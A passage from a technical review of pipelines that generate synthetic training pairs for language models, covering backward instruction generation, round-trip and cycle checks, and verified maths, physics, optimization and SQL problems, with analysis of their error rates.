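A second example starts from a one-sentence announcement that Apple had bought Shazam, a music recognition app. The rewritten press release is eight paragraphs long and includes invented quotations from the chief executives of both companies. These may be acceptable, since the instruction asked for a mock press release. But the release's claim that Shazam was among the first apps featured in Apple's App Store has no basis in the source. The original pair had received the top score of 5, but the filter could not catch errors introduced afterwards.

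Rewriting therefore loses part of the advantage of the backward direction, because the trained model again imitates machine-written text and the pipeline doesn't check the new response against its source. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hallucination and suggest that future pipelines verify the information. A handful of examples isn't enough to estimate how often rewriting adds false claims. They also found that a smaller rewriting model produced worse training data, and they suggest that the rewriter may need considerable knowledge of its own. If so, some of the benefit comes from additions that the prompt discouraged.

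The same paper compares the two directions more directly. The team took 12,800 instructions from each of several collections, threw away the responses and had Llama-2-70B-chat write new ones. Models trained on the filtered backward instructions did better than those trained on instructions from Self-Instruct or from Alpaca, a later collection made in a similar way. The best results came from instructions that people had typed into ChatGPT. Starting from human text thus seems to produce better problems as well as more natural solutions, although some of the difference is probably due to the older model used for Self-Instruct.

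### Training both directions together

Humpback and its successor needed seed examples to get started, and LongForm needed a stronger model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, dispensed with both. Their method sorts a collection of paragraphs by a crude rule: any paragraph with a question mark is a question, and any other is an answer. After a model has tidied up the wording, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B train each other:

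1. The forward model writes an answer to each existing question.
2. The backward model trains to recover the existing question from that answer.
3. The backward model writes a question for each existing answer.
4. The forward model trains to recover the existing answer from that question.

In both training steps, the machine-written text is the input and the existing text is the target, so each model benefits from back-translation. But the finished dataset includes both existing answers paired with new questions and existing questions paired with new answers, so a model trained on it also imitates machine-written answers.

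An optional filter then applies a round-trip check. For each pair, the opposite model tries to reconstruct the existing half from the machine-written half. The filter converts the original and the reconstruction into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and measures the distance between the two lists. It groups similar texts and discards the 5 percent of each group with the largest distances.

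The table shows average scores on four general benchmarks or, for the medical collection, on medical and biology-related exam questions. The comparison method is ordinary back-translation with 5 to 20 percent of the original pairs as seed examples, and the table gives its best result.

| Source of the texts | Before training | Back-translation with seeds | Cycle-Instruct, no filter | Cycle-Instruct, filtered | Training on complete pairs |
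|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| Dolly | 47.1 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Medical flashcards | 58.9 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 62.6 |
| Chat logs | 47.1 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| WikiHow articles | 47.1 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 51.1 | 51.0 |

Training in both directions did better than back-translation with seeds on every collection except the medical one, where the unfiltered version did slightly worse. It also did nearly as well as training on complete pairs. That is less impressive for the chat logs and WikiHow, because GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had written the missing halves of their "complete" pairs.

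The cycle check contributed little. Shen and colleagues write that it helped on every benchmark, but the score on Dolly fell slightly, and the average gain on four collections was less than one point. The check could hardly have done more, because it removes 5 percent of the pairs however many are faulty. If a third were faulty, most of those would remain even if every discarded pair were faulty.

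Dolly, a collection of human-written tasks, was hard for this method because many of its answers make sense only with their instructions. One answer lists seven creatures and the number of legs each has. The original instruction was to classify them as having two or four legs. From this answer, ordinary back-translation produced "Write a program that prints the number of legs of a given animal." Cycle-Instruct's first round produced a request to extract nouns and verbs from a sentence about a dog, a cat and two people, and its second produced an instruction to classify words as nouns or verbs.

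The last version is again a classification task, which Shen and colleagues present as progress, but a list of legs doesn't answer it, so the pair is still mismatched. Even so, the Dolly score rose from 51.1 after one round to 52.6 after two and 53.1 after three. As with Self-Instruct, a model seems able to learn the general form of a task from pairs whose content is wrong. GPT-4o mini rated the relevance of Cycle-Instruct's questions on Dolly at 9.9 out of 10 on average, which suggests that relevance scores are as lenient here as they were for LongForm.

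### Inferring the question from the answer

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, use a cycle check in the forward direction. Their subject is maths, science and code rather than general instructions, but the check would work for any written response. They start from about 88,000 existing questions without answers. A model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family writes up to eight solutions to each, and the same model then examines every solution in three stages:

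1. It reads the solution alone, infers what the question was, and compares this with the original question.
2. It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the solution is complete and correct.

In the strictest setting, the model repeats each stage five times, and a solution has to pass every time. Since the first stage takes two calls to the model, checking eight solutions to one question can take 160 calls.

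The later stages are necessary because the first, the cycle check, tests only whether a response addresses the question. Suppose the response to the problem about Mia's pencils is "Mia has 5 packs of 3 pencils and gives 2 pencils away, so she has 17 left." This would pass despite the wrong answer, because anyone could infer the question from it. The correct response "13" would fail, because it could answer many other questions. A cycle check on its own therefore favours responses that restate the problem, whether or not they solve it. It should be good at catching off-topic responses and solutions to a different problem, the equivalent of Humpback's mismatches.

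The table shows how Qwen3-4B, a small model, did on two maths competitions after training on its own solutions. In all but the first two rows, each solution had to pass five repeated checks.

| Training data | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Unfiltered solutions | 62.3% | 41.0% |
| Solutions that passed a single correctness prompt | 64.7% | 43.7% |
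| Solutions that passed all three stages | 69.3% | 46.0% |

The three-stage check beat the correctness prompt by 4.6 and 2.3 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cycle step, because the three-stage check also adds the search for errors and a stricter correctness prompt. It uses four times as many calls, and each extra call is another chance to reject a bad solution.

The AIME result looks fragile too. With three repetitions instead of five, the full check led to a score of only 61.0 percent, below the result for unfiltered solutions. The HMMT scores are steadier, at 44.7, 45.7 and 46.0 percent for one, three and five repetitions. The filter probably helps in maths, but by less than the gain in the best row. The case for filtering is stronger in code, where training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse and training on filtered ones improved it.

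All three stages rely on the model that wrote the solution, and Lee and Liang warn that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

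## Word problems written from equations

When a pipeline starts from an equation, a program can compute the correct answer before a model writes the problem. The model only has to turn the calculation into a story. A later check can compare two numbers, which is much easier than judging whether two texts mean the same thing.

### From a grammar to a story and back

Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *MathCAMPS*, wrote 4,900 school maths problems this way. They meant them as a test for language models, but the same method can produce training pairs, and they checked a sample by hand. The problems cover 44 skills from the Common Core, a curriculum that 41 US states use. The pipeline has five steps:

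1. A grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid expressions, generates a random symbolic problem for one skill. Filters enforce the curriculum's limits, such as no intermediate result above 20 for first-grade addition. Another step deletes statements that the answer doesn't depend on.
2. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, computes the answer. Two small custom programs handle comparisons and lists of factors.
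3. GPT-4 reads two symbolic problems with hand-written wordings and then writes a wording for the new problem. For story problems, it also gets a random theme, such as "Pirate ship".
4. GPT-4 reads the same two examples in reverse and translates the new story back into symbols, without seeing the original problem.
5. A solver computes the answer to the recovered problem. The pipeline keeps the story if this answer matches the original one.

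Step 5 compares answers because the same story can have several correct symbolic forms. For Mia's problem, one form might calculate 5 × 3 − 2 directly, while another first defines the number of pencils she bought. Pipelines for optimization problems compare a solver's best values for the same reason.

The team produced 9,607 problems for about $330, or 3.4 cents each. That count includes follow-up questions, which went through the same check.

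### How many stories were wrong

Mishra and colleagues randomly sampled 245 stories from the set as it stood before the check, solved them by hand and compared their answers with the computed ones. In 30 stories (12.2 percent), the answer differed from that of the underlying symbolic problem. The check had discarded 25 of these 30, along with 7 faithful stories.

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
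| Faithful | 208 | 7 | 215 |
| Unfaithful | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 213 | 32 | 245 |

The paper reports that 210 of the 215 kept stories were faithful, but these counts can't be right if the check discarded 32 of 245. The faithful share is 97.7 percent either way.

In the terms of the filter formula, a is 215/245, or 0.878. The pass rate of valid pairs, s, is 208/215, or 0.967, and the pass rate of invalid ones, e, is 5/30, or 0.167. The valid share after filtering is then

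0.878 × 0.967 / (0.878 × 0.967 + 0.122 × 0.167) = 0.977

The filter therefore reduces the unfaithful share from 12.2 to 2.3 percent and discards about 3 percent of the good stories. It works far better than the filter Alberti and colleagues used for reading questions. But 30 unfaithful stories are too few to measure e precisely. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 34 percent, which would leave between 1 and 5 percent of the kept stories unfaithful.

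### Which errors survive

A story with the wrong answer can pass only if the translation back into symbols undoes the mistake. In an invented example, the symbolic problem gives a = 12 and b = a − 4 and asks for b, which is 8. GPT-4 writes, "Mia has 12 pencils, which is 4 fewer than Ben has. How many pencils does Ben have?" The answer to this story is 16.

If GPT-4 then reads its story correctly, it recovers b = a + 4. The answers, 16 and 8, differ, so the pipeline discards the story. But if GPT-4 treats "fewer" as a cue to subtract, as it did when writing, it recovers b = a − 4. The answers then match, and the consistent but wrong pair goes into the collection with 8 as its solution.

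The hand check suggests that such double errors are more common than chance would predict. GPT-4's translations gave the wrong answer for 7 of the 215 faithful stories, or about 3 percent. At that rate, it would misread about one of the 30 unfaithful stories, and not every misreading would restore the original answer, yet five of the 30 survived. Some of these five may be ambiguous, so that GPT-4 reads them one way and a person another. The two examples may also contribute, since GPT-4 is given the same ones for writing and reading, and they could bias both steps in the same way.

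The hand check also compares only answers, so it can miss a story that calls for a different operation from the one in the equation. If the equation is 2 + 2 and the story calls for 2 × 2, the story passes both checks. This is harmless when training uses only the final answer, but if the pair includes the worked calculation, the model would learn to add where it should multiply.

Another kind of error needs no misreading at all. *Neurosymbolic Data Generation for Math Reasoning* describes a pipeline that converts an existing problem into symbols, alters them and translates the result back into words. One of its sample problems concerns a rectangle with a perimeter of 17 and an unknown width w and length l. The story describes two calculations in words, which amount to:

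l = 16(8w − 7)

17 = 2(w + l) − 17

The given answer is a width of 1, which makes the length 16. These values satisfy both equations, but a 1 by 16 rectangle has a perimeter of 34. The equations don't include the geometric definition of perimeter, but the story implies it, and it contradicts the second equation, so the problem is ill-posed. A round-trip check would probably pass it, because translating the story accurately gives the same equations and the same answer.

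A pipeline that searches for difficult problems may favour faulty stories. Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*, have a model alter problems written in SymPy code, compute the new answers with SymPy and have the model put the new problems into words. They repeatedly adjust the alteration prompt so that the model they want to train gets the new problems wrong. If a story doesn't match its equations, a model that solves the story correctly will also be marked wrong, because its answer will differ from the computed one. Yeo and colleagues include safeguards against overlong problems, unrelated contexts and redundant operations, but a story can avoid all three faults and still not match its equations.

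The generated data still helped despite any such errors. Starting from 100 existing problems, training on the generated ones improved average performance by 8 percent, while training on the 100 alone improved it by 4 percent.

### MathGenie starts from worked solutions

Equations from a grammar cover only problems that a program can solve, and Mishra and colleagues' 44 skills are less than a fifth of the Common Core's standards up to eighth grade. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MathGenie*, started instead from 15,000 problems with human-written solutions. These came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and MATH, a collection of competition problems. All the models in the pipeline are versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters:

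1. One model alters a solution by changing its numbers, replacing its objects or adding a step. It then alters the altered versions again, so they move further from the original.
2. A second model, trained on the original pairs in reverse, writes a question for each altered solution.
3. A third model writes several new solutions to each question, mixing text with code that it runs.
4. The pipeline drops the question if these solutions reach different answers.
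5. The third model checks each remaining solution by writing and running more code, and the pipeline drops those that fail.

Writing a question from a solution is meant to keep the question solvable. In an example from the paper, a model altered a shopping question directly and made part of the purchase cost more than the whole, so the question had no answer. A model that works from the arithmetic is less likely to make this mistake. But no solver has checked the altered solution, so it may contain errors.

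MathGenie uses the altered solution only to write the question. Neither filter compares the altered solution's answer with the answers to the finished question, which would have provided a round-trip check. The solutions to the finished questions therefore come from a forward pipeline, in which one model both solves the problem and judges the result.

Lu and colleagues tested the judging step on questions from existing benchmarks, whose right answers they knew. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

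| Test questions | Solutions that were correct | Correct solutions accepted | Accepted solutions that were correct | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.4% | 98.5% | 89.3% | 75% |
| MATH | 49.5% | 94.7% | 64.5% | 51% |

The judge rarely rejected a correct solution, but it accepted at least half of the wrong ones. On MATH, its e was therefore about three times that of the MathCAMPS check, and on GSM8K it was about four and a half times as high. More than a third of the solutions it accepted on the competition problems were wrong.

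The error rate of the generated pairs could be lower, because the agreement filter removes many mistakes before the judge evaluates the pairs, though it doesn't remove mistakes the model makes every time. On the other hand, benchmark questions are designed to have correct answers, while a generated question may not have one.

The pipeline produced 170,000 pairs, 110,000 of them based on GSM8K and 60,000 on MATH. Lu and colleagues used the pairs to train Mistral 7B, a small open model.

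| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No generated pairs | 74.2% | 42.2% |
| Generated pairs without the judging step | 79.3% | 43.8% |
| Generated pairs with the judging step | 80.5% | 45.1% |

On GSM8K, most of the improvement came from the generated pairs themselves. On MATH, where many more solutions are wrong, nearly half of the improvement came from the judging step. Writing questions from altered solutions worked slightly better than altering the questions directly, averaging 72.0 percent over five benchmarks compared with 70.6 percent.

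### Physics problems with programs as solutions

A program can express more than an equation can, and running it prevents arithmetic errors. Sharan, Hebbale and Kumar (2026), in *Infinite Problem Generator*, expanded 165 textbook mechanics problems into 1,335 new ones. They first converted a list of physics formulas into Python functions, so that v = u + at became a function that returns a final speed. For each new problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, picked three to five formulas, wrote a problem around them with one unknown quantity, and then wrote a program meant to find the unknown using only those formulas.

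The pipeline accepts the problem if the program runs, returns a finite number and passes basic plausibility tests, such as time being positive. If the program fails, the model tries again with the error message in its prompt. Each accepted problem took between 22 and 122 calls to the model.

Sharan and colleagues report a verification success rate of 99.85 percent, meaning that all but 2 of 1,335 programs returned a finite number. This check doesn't establish that a program's inputs match the numbers in the story, that its operations describe the physical situation, or that its output is the quantity the question asks for. Gemini wrote both the story and the program, and there is no independent answer to compare the output with.

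Sharan and colleagues used a newer Google model, Gemini 3, to check for these faults. It classified more than 99 percent of the problems with two or three formulas as valid. In about 15 percent of those with four or more, it found that the program derived correct intermediate values but didn't go on to compute the requested quantity. These problems had all passed the execution check. The true rates are uncertain because a model from the same family may miss the same errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

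The audit also found that about 12 percent of the problems with two or three formulas mention quantities that the program never uses. Sharan and colleagues regard these as useful distractors, and their example, atmospheric pressure in a simple gravity problem, is harmless. But an unused quantity can also be a sign of a wrong solution, as when the story mentions a rough surface and the program leaves out friction.

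One of the paper's sample problems shows how loosely the formulas can constrain the program. It concerns a dart thrown at a log and lists six formulas. The program contains three formula functions but calls only one, to calculate a velocity that it never uses again. The answer comes from a quadratic equation that the model wrote directly into the code, which isn't one of the formulas the team had prepared. The equation may describe the collision well, but solving it doesn't test whether it is the right one.

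Sharan and colleagues also had Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model, solve 123 of the problems. It matched the reference answer on 43 (35 percent), compared with 59 (48 percent) on physics questions from a difficult Indian entrance exam. They take this as a sign that their problems are sensible and hard. The 43 matches are some evidence that those particular problems are sensible. The other 80 could be failures by Qwen or wrong reference answers, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

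### ReSyn pairs each question with a verifier

In *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a verifier instead of a solution. This suits problems that are easier to check than to solve, such as Sudoku, and problems with several correct solutions. It also lets the model write problems it couldn't solve itself.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, uses about 100 keywords to write small Python programs that He and colleagues call environments. Each has three parts: a generator that draws random puzzles at a chosen difficulty, a template that turns a puzzle into a question, and a verifier that accepts or rejects an answer. Claude then reviews the code and, separately, checks sample questions for missing information and loopholes. If an environment fails, Claude can revise it once.

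Finally, He and colleagues have Claude attempt the puzzles, and they keep an environment only if Claude's success rate falls significantly as the difficulty rises. This removes verifiers that accept or reject everything, and it should catch many templates that don't match their verifiers. A verifier that is wrong only in unusual cases can still pass. Of roughly 800 environments, 418 survived and supplied 16,000 training questions.

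The paper's example shows how a question can be less exact than its verifier. The task is to find the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers, from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The verifier calculates this total exactly. For the grid in the paper it is 24, which includes the 2 in the starting square. The printed question doesn't specify whether the starting square counts, and a model that adds up only the squares it moves into would answer 22. Most solvers probably include the starting square, but running the verifier can't determine whether the question means them to.

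An unclear template affects every question made from it, about 38 on average here, whereas a badly worded story in MathCAMPS spoils only one pair. Template faults are also easier to find, because a person could realistically read all 418 templates and verifiers but not 16,000 separate problems.

Training on these questions with reinforcement learning raised the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 65.9 to 75.2 percent. Its GSM8K score rose from 82.3 to 91.4 percent, although the training data had no section devoted to maths. He and colleagues also compared sources of reward. Rewards from the code verifiers improved the BIG-Bench Hard score by 14 percent relative to the original model, while training on solutions written by Claude, without code or verifiers, improved it by 4 percent.

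## Optimization problems and database questions written from executable solutions

Optimization modelling turns a business description into variables for the decisions, constraints for the limits, and an objective to maximize or minimize. A program called a solver then finds the best decisions. Suppose a workshop earns $40 per desk and $30 per shelf. A desk takes two planks and an hour of work, and a shelf takes one plank and an hour. The workshop has 16 planks and 10 hours, and it can sell at most 7 desks. With x desks and y shelves, both whole numbers, the formulation is:

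maximize 40x + 30y

subject to 2x + y ≤ 16, x + y ≤ 10, x ≤ 7

The best plan is 6 desks and 4 shelves, for a profit of $360. A solver finds this plan instantly, so the difficult part is writing the formulation. A training pair therefore uses the description as the problem and the formulation, usually with code to run it, as the solution.

### OptMATH rebuilds the formulation

Lu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OptMATH*, start from formulations that a solver has already solved:

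1. More than 50 small programs generate random instances, each for one known type of problem, such as packing bins or scheduling jobs. A language model adjusts the programs' settings until the instances are solvable, quick to solve and about as complex as intended.
2. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, writes a business description of each instance. It then compares its draft with the formulation and revises it once.
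3. A second model, AutoFormulator, reads only the description and writes a new formulation with code for Gurobi, a commercial solver. AutoFormulator is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.
4. Gurobi solves both the original instance and the rebuilt one. If the optimal values match, the pipeline keeps the description together with the rebuilt formulation.

The pipeline rejected around 40 percent of a first batch of 120,000 easy problems. In a separate test on 500 instances, about 62 percent passed when DeepSeek-V3 revised its draft once, more than passed without revision. The final training set has about 150,000 pairs from this process.

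Lu and colleagues also checked a random 1 percent of the dataset by hand and judged 99.6 percent of that sample correct. This suggests that e, the pass rate of invalid pairs in the filter formula, is very low. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 616 would pass, and two or three of those would be wrong. If all 384 rejected pairs were also wrong, e would be about 0.6 percent. If only a quarter of them were wrong, and the rest were sound pairs whose description no longer matched the original instance, e would be about 2.5 percent. Both figures are far below the 17 percent for the MathCAMPS stories. A likely reason is that the best value of an optimization problem depends on many numbers at once, so a mistake is less likely to produce the right value by accident than in a school maths problem.

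The check also rejects good problems, because AutoFormulator sometimes fails on a sound description. The training set therefore leans towards problems that AutoFormulator can already formulate, although retraining it on the accepted pairs gradually extends that range. Lu and colleagues filtered the rejected pairs further and kept difficult ones as a test set, OptMATH-Bench, of which DeepSeek-V3 solves 32.6 percent.

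Another 50,000 training pairs come from altering existing descriptions, for example by adding a constraint. These have no original instance to solve, so a model formulates each one twice, and the pipeline compares the two results. This is forward generation, and the check misses any mistake the model makes both times. Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 50,000 examples from each source. It averaged 72.1 percent across four benchmarks with the unaltered problems, 69.2 percent with the altered ones, and 73.1 percent with an equal mix. They write that the altered problems help more with difficult tasks, but the model scored 23.6 percent on OptMATH-Bench after training on those alone, compared with 31.1 percent for the unaltered ones.

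The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models before and after training on 100,000 examples. NL4OPT contains short textbook-style problems, and MAMO ComplexLP contains longer ones.

| Model size | All four benchmarks | NL4OPT | MAMO ComplexLP | OptMATH-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1% → 49% | 0% → 46% | 1% → 23% | 0% → 19% |
| 7 billion | 62% → 74% | 87% → 87% | 22% → 49% | 2% → 30% |
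| 32 billion | 67% → 77% | 93% → 97% | 45% → 56% | 9% → 36% |

Much of the smallest model's gain probably comes from learning to write working Gurobi code. The larger models could already do that for simple problems, and they improved mainly on the harder benchmarks. Scores on OptMATH-Bench overstate the improvement, since its problems come from the same pipeline as the training data.

### Different problems with the same optimum

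Matching optimal values don't prove that two formulations describe the same problem. If the workshop's formulation omits the constraint x ≤ 7, the best plan is still 6 desks and 4 shelves, and the profit is still $360. The omission affects the result only when the numbers change. If each desk brought in $70 of profit, for example, the workshop would earn $550 with the limit and $560 without it.

The loss harms the training data if AutoFormulator caused it, but not if DeepSeek-V3 did. If DeepSeek-V3 leaves the limit out of the description and AutoFormulator correctly formulates that description, the pair passes and is good, because the description and the rebuilt formulation match. If the description includes the limit and AutoFormulator leaves it out, the pair also passes, but its solution is wrong.

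Variable types can be wrong in the same way. A formulation that allows fractions of a desk also gives 6 desks, 4 shelves and $360, so the comparison can't detect the mistake. It can detect the mistake in other problems, such as a benchmark problem about hiring workers, where the optimum is 28,250 but a model that allowed fractional workers got 28,125.

Solving both formulations again with different numbers would expose many of these errors, but even that isn't a complete test. Imagine a buyer who wants the workshop's planks and hours, and offers u dollars per plank and v dollars per hour. The workshop will sell only if the materials and time for each product bring in at least as much as the product would. The buyer's problem is:

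minimize 16u + 10v

subject to 2u + v ≥ 40, u + v ≥ 30, with u and v at least 0

The cheapest offer is $10 per plank and $20 per hour, for a total of $360. Finding this offer is the dual of the workshop's problem without the sales limit and with fractions allowed. A theorem of linear programming guarantees that the two problems have the same optimal value whenever an optimum exists. A language model is unlikely to write the dual by accident, so forgotten limits and wrong variable types are more practical concerns. Still, the example shows that comparing optimal values cannot establish equivalence. Logic can sometimes settle whether formal mathematical statements are equivalent, but Lu and colleagues describe exact equivalence between optimization formulations as an open research question.

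### Recovering hard dynamic programming problems

In dynamic programming, the formulation also has to track how a situation changes from one decision to the next. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a warehouse has an "end-of-period capacity" of 3 units and customers buy at least one unit in every period, so the warehouse can start a period with 4 units. GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all treated 3 as the limit throughout.

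In the forward pipeline, GPT-4o adapts a textbook problem to a new setting and solves it five times, each time with a different role in the prompt, such as professor or student. The pipeline keeps the solutions that agree with the majority. If most attempts misread a capacity in the same way, the wrong answer becomes the pseudo-label. If no answer gets a majority, the pipeline drops the problem. A hard problem therefore enters the dataset with the right answer only if most of GPT-4o's attempts are correct.

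The backward pipeline alters the numbers in a textbook solution program, runs the program to get a reference answer, and has GPT-4o write a problem description from the code. GPT-4o then attempts the new problem in the same five roles without seeing the program. Because the pipeline can check each attempt against the reference answer, it keeps the problem even when only one attempt is correct and the other four agree on a different answer.

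When an attempt fails, GPT-4o receives its own code and the reference program, with an instruction to find the difference. It revises its reasoning, then writes a new formulation and program, and can repeat this up to six times. The procedure recovered about 20.8 percent of the problems that had failed in all five roles. Recovered problems make up nearly all of the team's reinforcement learning data.

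However, showing GPT-4o the reference program can also let a faulty pair pass. Suppose the description wrongly states that the warehouse can never hold more than 3 units, while the program allows 4 at the start. GPT-4o's first answer follows the description, so the pipeline marks it wrong. After seeing the program, GPT-4o may allow 4 units and match the reference answer, in which case the faulty pair passes. Zhou and colleagues try to discourage this by having GPT-4o revise its reasoning before it writes a new solution, but the revised reasoning can still contain information found only in the program.

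A failed recovery doesn't prove that a description is faulty either. The team tried the procedure on its 91 textbook problems, and GPT-4o reached the right answer within six attempts on 64 of them.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two directions by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 to 32,000 examples. Backward pairs worked best in small quantities, but their benefit levelled off because they all reuse the textbook formulations. Forward pairs helped little at first and more as their number grew. At the larger sizes, an equal mix beat either direction alone. These results fit the idea that correctness matters most when data is scarce and variety matters more when it is plentiful.

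The final model, DPLM, solved 58.3 percent of a 132-problem benchmark, compared with 38.6 percent for GPT-4o, which wrote DPLM's training data. The researchers also inspected the correct answers by hand and found that 8.0 percent of DPLM's and 2.4 percent of GPT-4o's came from wrong formulations. These percentages represent only a few answers, but they are direct evidence that a wrong formulation can produce a matching number.

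### What a description must keep and what it must hide

A description has to contain everything needed to rebuild the formulation without revealing the solution. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SLAI T-Rex*, set out detailed rules for this. Their pipeline resembles OptMATH and produces documents for further training of DeepSeek-V4 models. The model that writes the description has these instructions:

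- Keep every coefficient, bound and unit, and keep each number attached to the right item.
- Hide the optimal value, the values of the variables, the solver's status message and any code or model files.
- Vary the industry, the person asking, the reason for the decision, the planning horizon, the style of names and the units.

Units appear on both the first and last lists, presumably because a writer may switch from kilograms to tonnes but must then convert every number. Other rules prevent a new story from changing the type of problem. For example, a table of transport costs must not become a vehicle routing problem unless the original has vehicles and an order of stops. A program also checks the finished description for leaked answers.

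A model then rebuilds the formulation, and Gurobi compares the optimal values, as in OptMATH. Li and colleagues add structural checks because different formulations can share an optimum. For a problem about where to open facilities, the rebuilt program must link the decision to open a site to the decision to serve customers from it. Such a rule can catch a missing constraint that doesn't affect the optimum, but it is less likely to catch a wrong number in a constraint that is present.

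The rebuilding model also receives the structural rules for its type of problem, which makes the test of the description less strict. If the description omits the condition that only open sites can serve customers, the model can add it from the rules. The result then passes, and the training document contains a solution with a condition that its problem description lacks.

The pipeline also drops original instances where the best plan is to do nothing or where no constraint creates a real trade-off. This removes some of the cases in which a lost constraint would go unnoticed. The workshop problem would still pass this filter because planks and hours both limit production, even though the sales limit does not.

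An example in *SLAI T-Rex* shows why a solver should compute the reference answer. The authors constructed it by hand, with three possible sites (A, B and C) and three customer zones, and give 590 as the lowest cost, from opening B and C. But by their table, opening A and C is cheaper, at 585: 200 to open the two sites, 160 to serve the first zone from A, and 225 to serve the other two from C. The actual pipeline should avoid such errors because Gurobi solves every original instance.

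### Questions written from database queries

SQL is a language for retrieving information from databases. Each problem consists of a question in ordinary language and a description of the database, and the solution is an SQL query. A computer can check whether the query runs without errors, but a query that runs may still answer a different question from the one asked.

Suppose the question is "How many customers ordered in March?" and the query counts the March orders. If 25 customers placed 40 orders, the query runs without error but returns 40 instead of 25. In a database where every customer ordered only once, it would return the right number. Comparing results on one database therefore has the same weakness as comparing optimal values on one instance.

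Results on Spider, a benchmark with about 200 databases, suggest how often a wrong query returns the right result by coincidence. One Spider score checks whether a model's query and the reference query return the same result on a single database, and a stricter score checks this on several altered versions of the database. In *Skeletons Matter*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 85.7 percent on the first measure and 78.2 percent on the stricter one. This suggests that about 9 percent of the queries that passed the first check matched only by coincidence.

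Ji and colleagues generated their training pairs from query skeletons, which are queries without their table names, column names and values:

1. They test the model they want to train on existing questions and collect the skeletons it gets wrong more than 20 percent of the time. A second model learns from these and writes new ones.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger Alibaba model, fills each skeleton with tables and columns from a real database. Rules remove queries that don't run or that join tables incorrectly.
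3. The same model writes a question for the query.
4. It then reasons step by step about whether the question and query match, and revises the query if they don't.

The last step matters because the earlier checks cover only the query. Ji and colleagues don't report how many pairs this step changed, but they did train a model without it. The table shows single-database accuracy for their 7-billion-parameter model. BIRD is a harder benchmark, and its human-written pairs also contain errors.

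| Training data | Spider development set | Spider test set | BIRD development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written pairs only | 83.3% | 82.8% | 57.5% |
| With 10,000 generated pairs, no matching step | 82.6% | 84.1% | 59.3% |
| With 10,000 generated pairs and the matching step | 85.7% | 84.7% | 61.4% |

Unchecked pairs made the model slightly worse on one test set and better on the other two. The matching step improved all three scores by 0.6 to 3.1 points.

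The same paper compares the two directions without the step that targets weak skeletons, and neither has a clear advantage. On BIRD, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.6 percent with the query written first and 58.8 percent with the question written first. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 63.1 percent with the query first and 64.0 percent with the question first. Targeting weak skeletons helped more than the choice of direction, raising the scores to 61.4 percent for the smaller model and 65.1 percent for the larger one.

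### Queries that run but make no sense

A query can also match its question and still be useless. *SemanticAgent* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query that averages the identification codes of California schools. The codes look like numbers, so the query runs, but the average means nothing. The question "What is the average school code?" would be faithful to this query, so a check that only compares the two would accept the pair.

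Gao and colleagues have a model examine each database and write notes on what every column means and which operations make sense for it. The model uses these notes to write a question and a plan before it writes the query. It then runs the query, checks for violations of the notes and makes repairs.

They compared the results with data from three other methods. For each query that ran, a language model judged whether the question matched it. The table gives scores out of 100 for BIRD and for Spider 2.0, a benchmark with complex business databases. The last column multiplies the two Spider 2.0 scores to estimate the share of all generated pairs in which the query runs and matches the question.

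| Method | BIRD: runs | BIRD: matches | Spider 2.0: runs | Spider 2.0: matches | Spider 2.0: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS | 91.4 | 95.1 | 21.1 | 89.9 | 18.9 |
| SynQL | 90.1 | 92.2 | 25.8 | 94.2 | 24.3 |
| OmniSQL | 94.8 | 97.4 | 35.3 | 90.4 | 31.9 |
| SemanticAgent | 92.1 | 91.3 | 63.1 | 72.2 | 45.6 |

If we read the matching scores as shares of pairs, about 9 percent of SemanticAgent's working queries for BIRD and 28 percent for Spider 2.0 don't match their questions. These are the highest mismatch rates in both comparisons, which is surprising for a method designed to improve meaning. Its rate on the original Spider was the lowest, at about 6 percent. Gao and colleagues argue that the other methods' working queries for Spider 2.0 are mostly simple and therefore easier to match. That is plausible, and SemanticAgent does produce the most usable pairs per attempt. But its true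 mismatch rates may be even higher, because the same Qwen3 model wrote and judged its pairs.

Training on SemanticAgent's data nevertheless gave the best results on both benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 62.4 percent on BIRD and 9.3 percent on Spider 2.0, compared with 59.8 and 7.1 percent for OmniSQL, the next-best method. SemanticAgent's queries were more varied and more often complex, which seems to have outweighed the extra mismatches on these difficult benchmarks.

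## Statements translated into formal language and back

Mathematicians can write proofs in formal languages like Lean and Isabelle. Each comes with a program, called a proof assistant, that can check every step of a proof, but the program can't check whether the proved statement is the one somebody had in mind.

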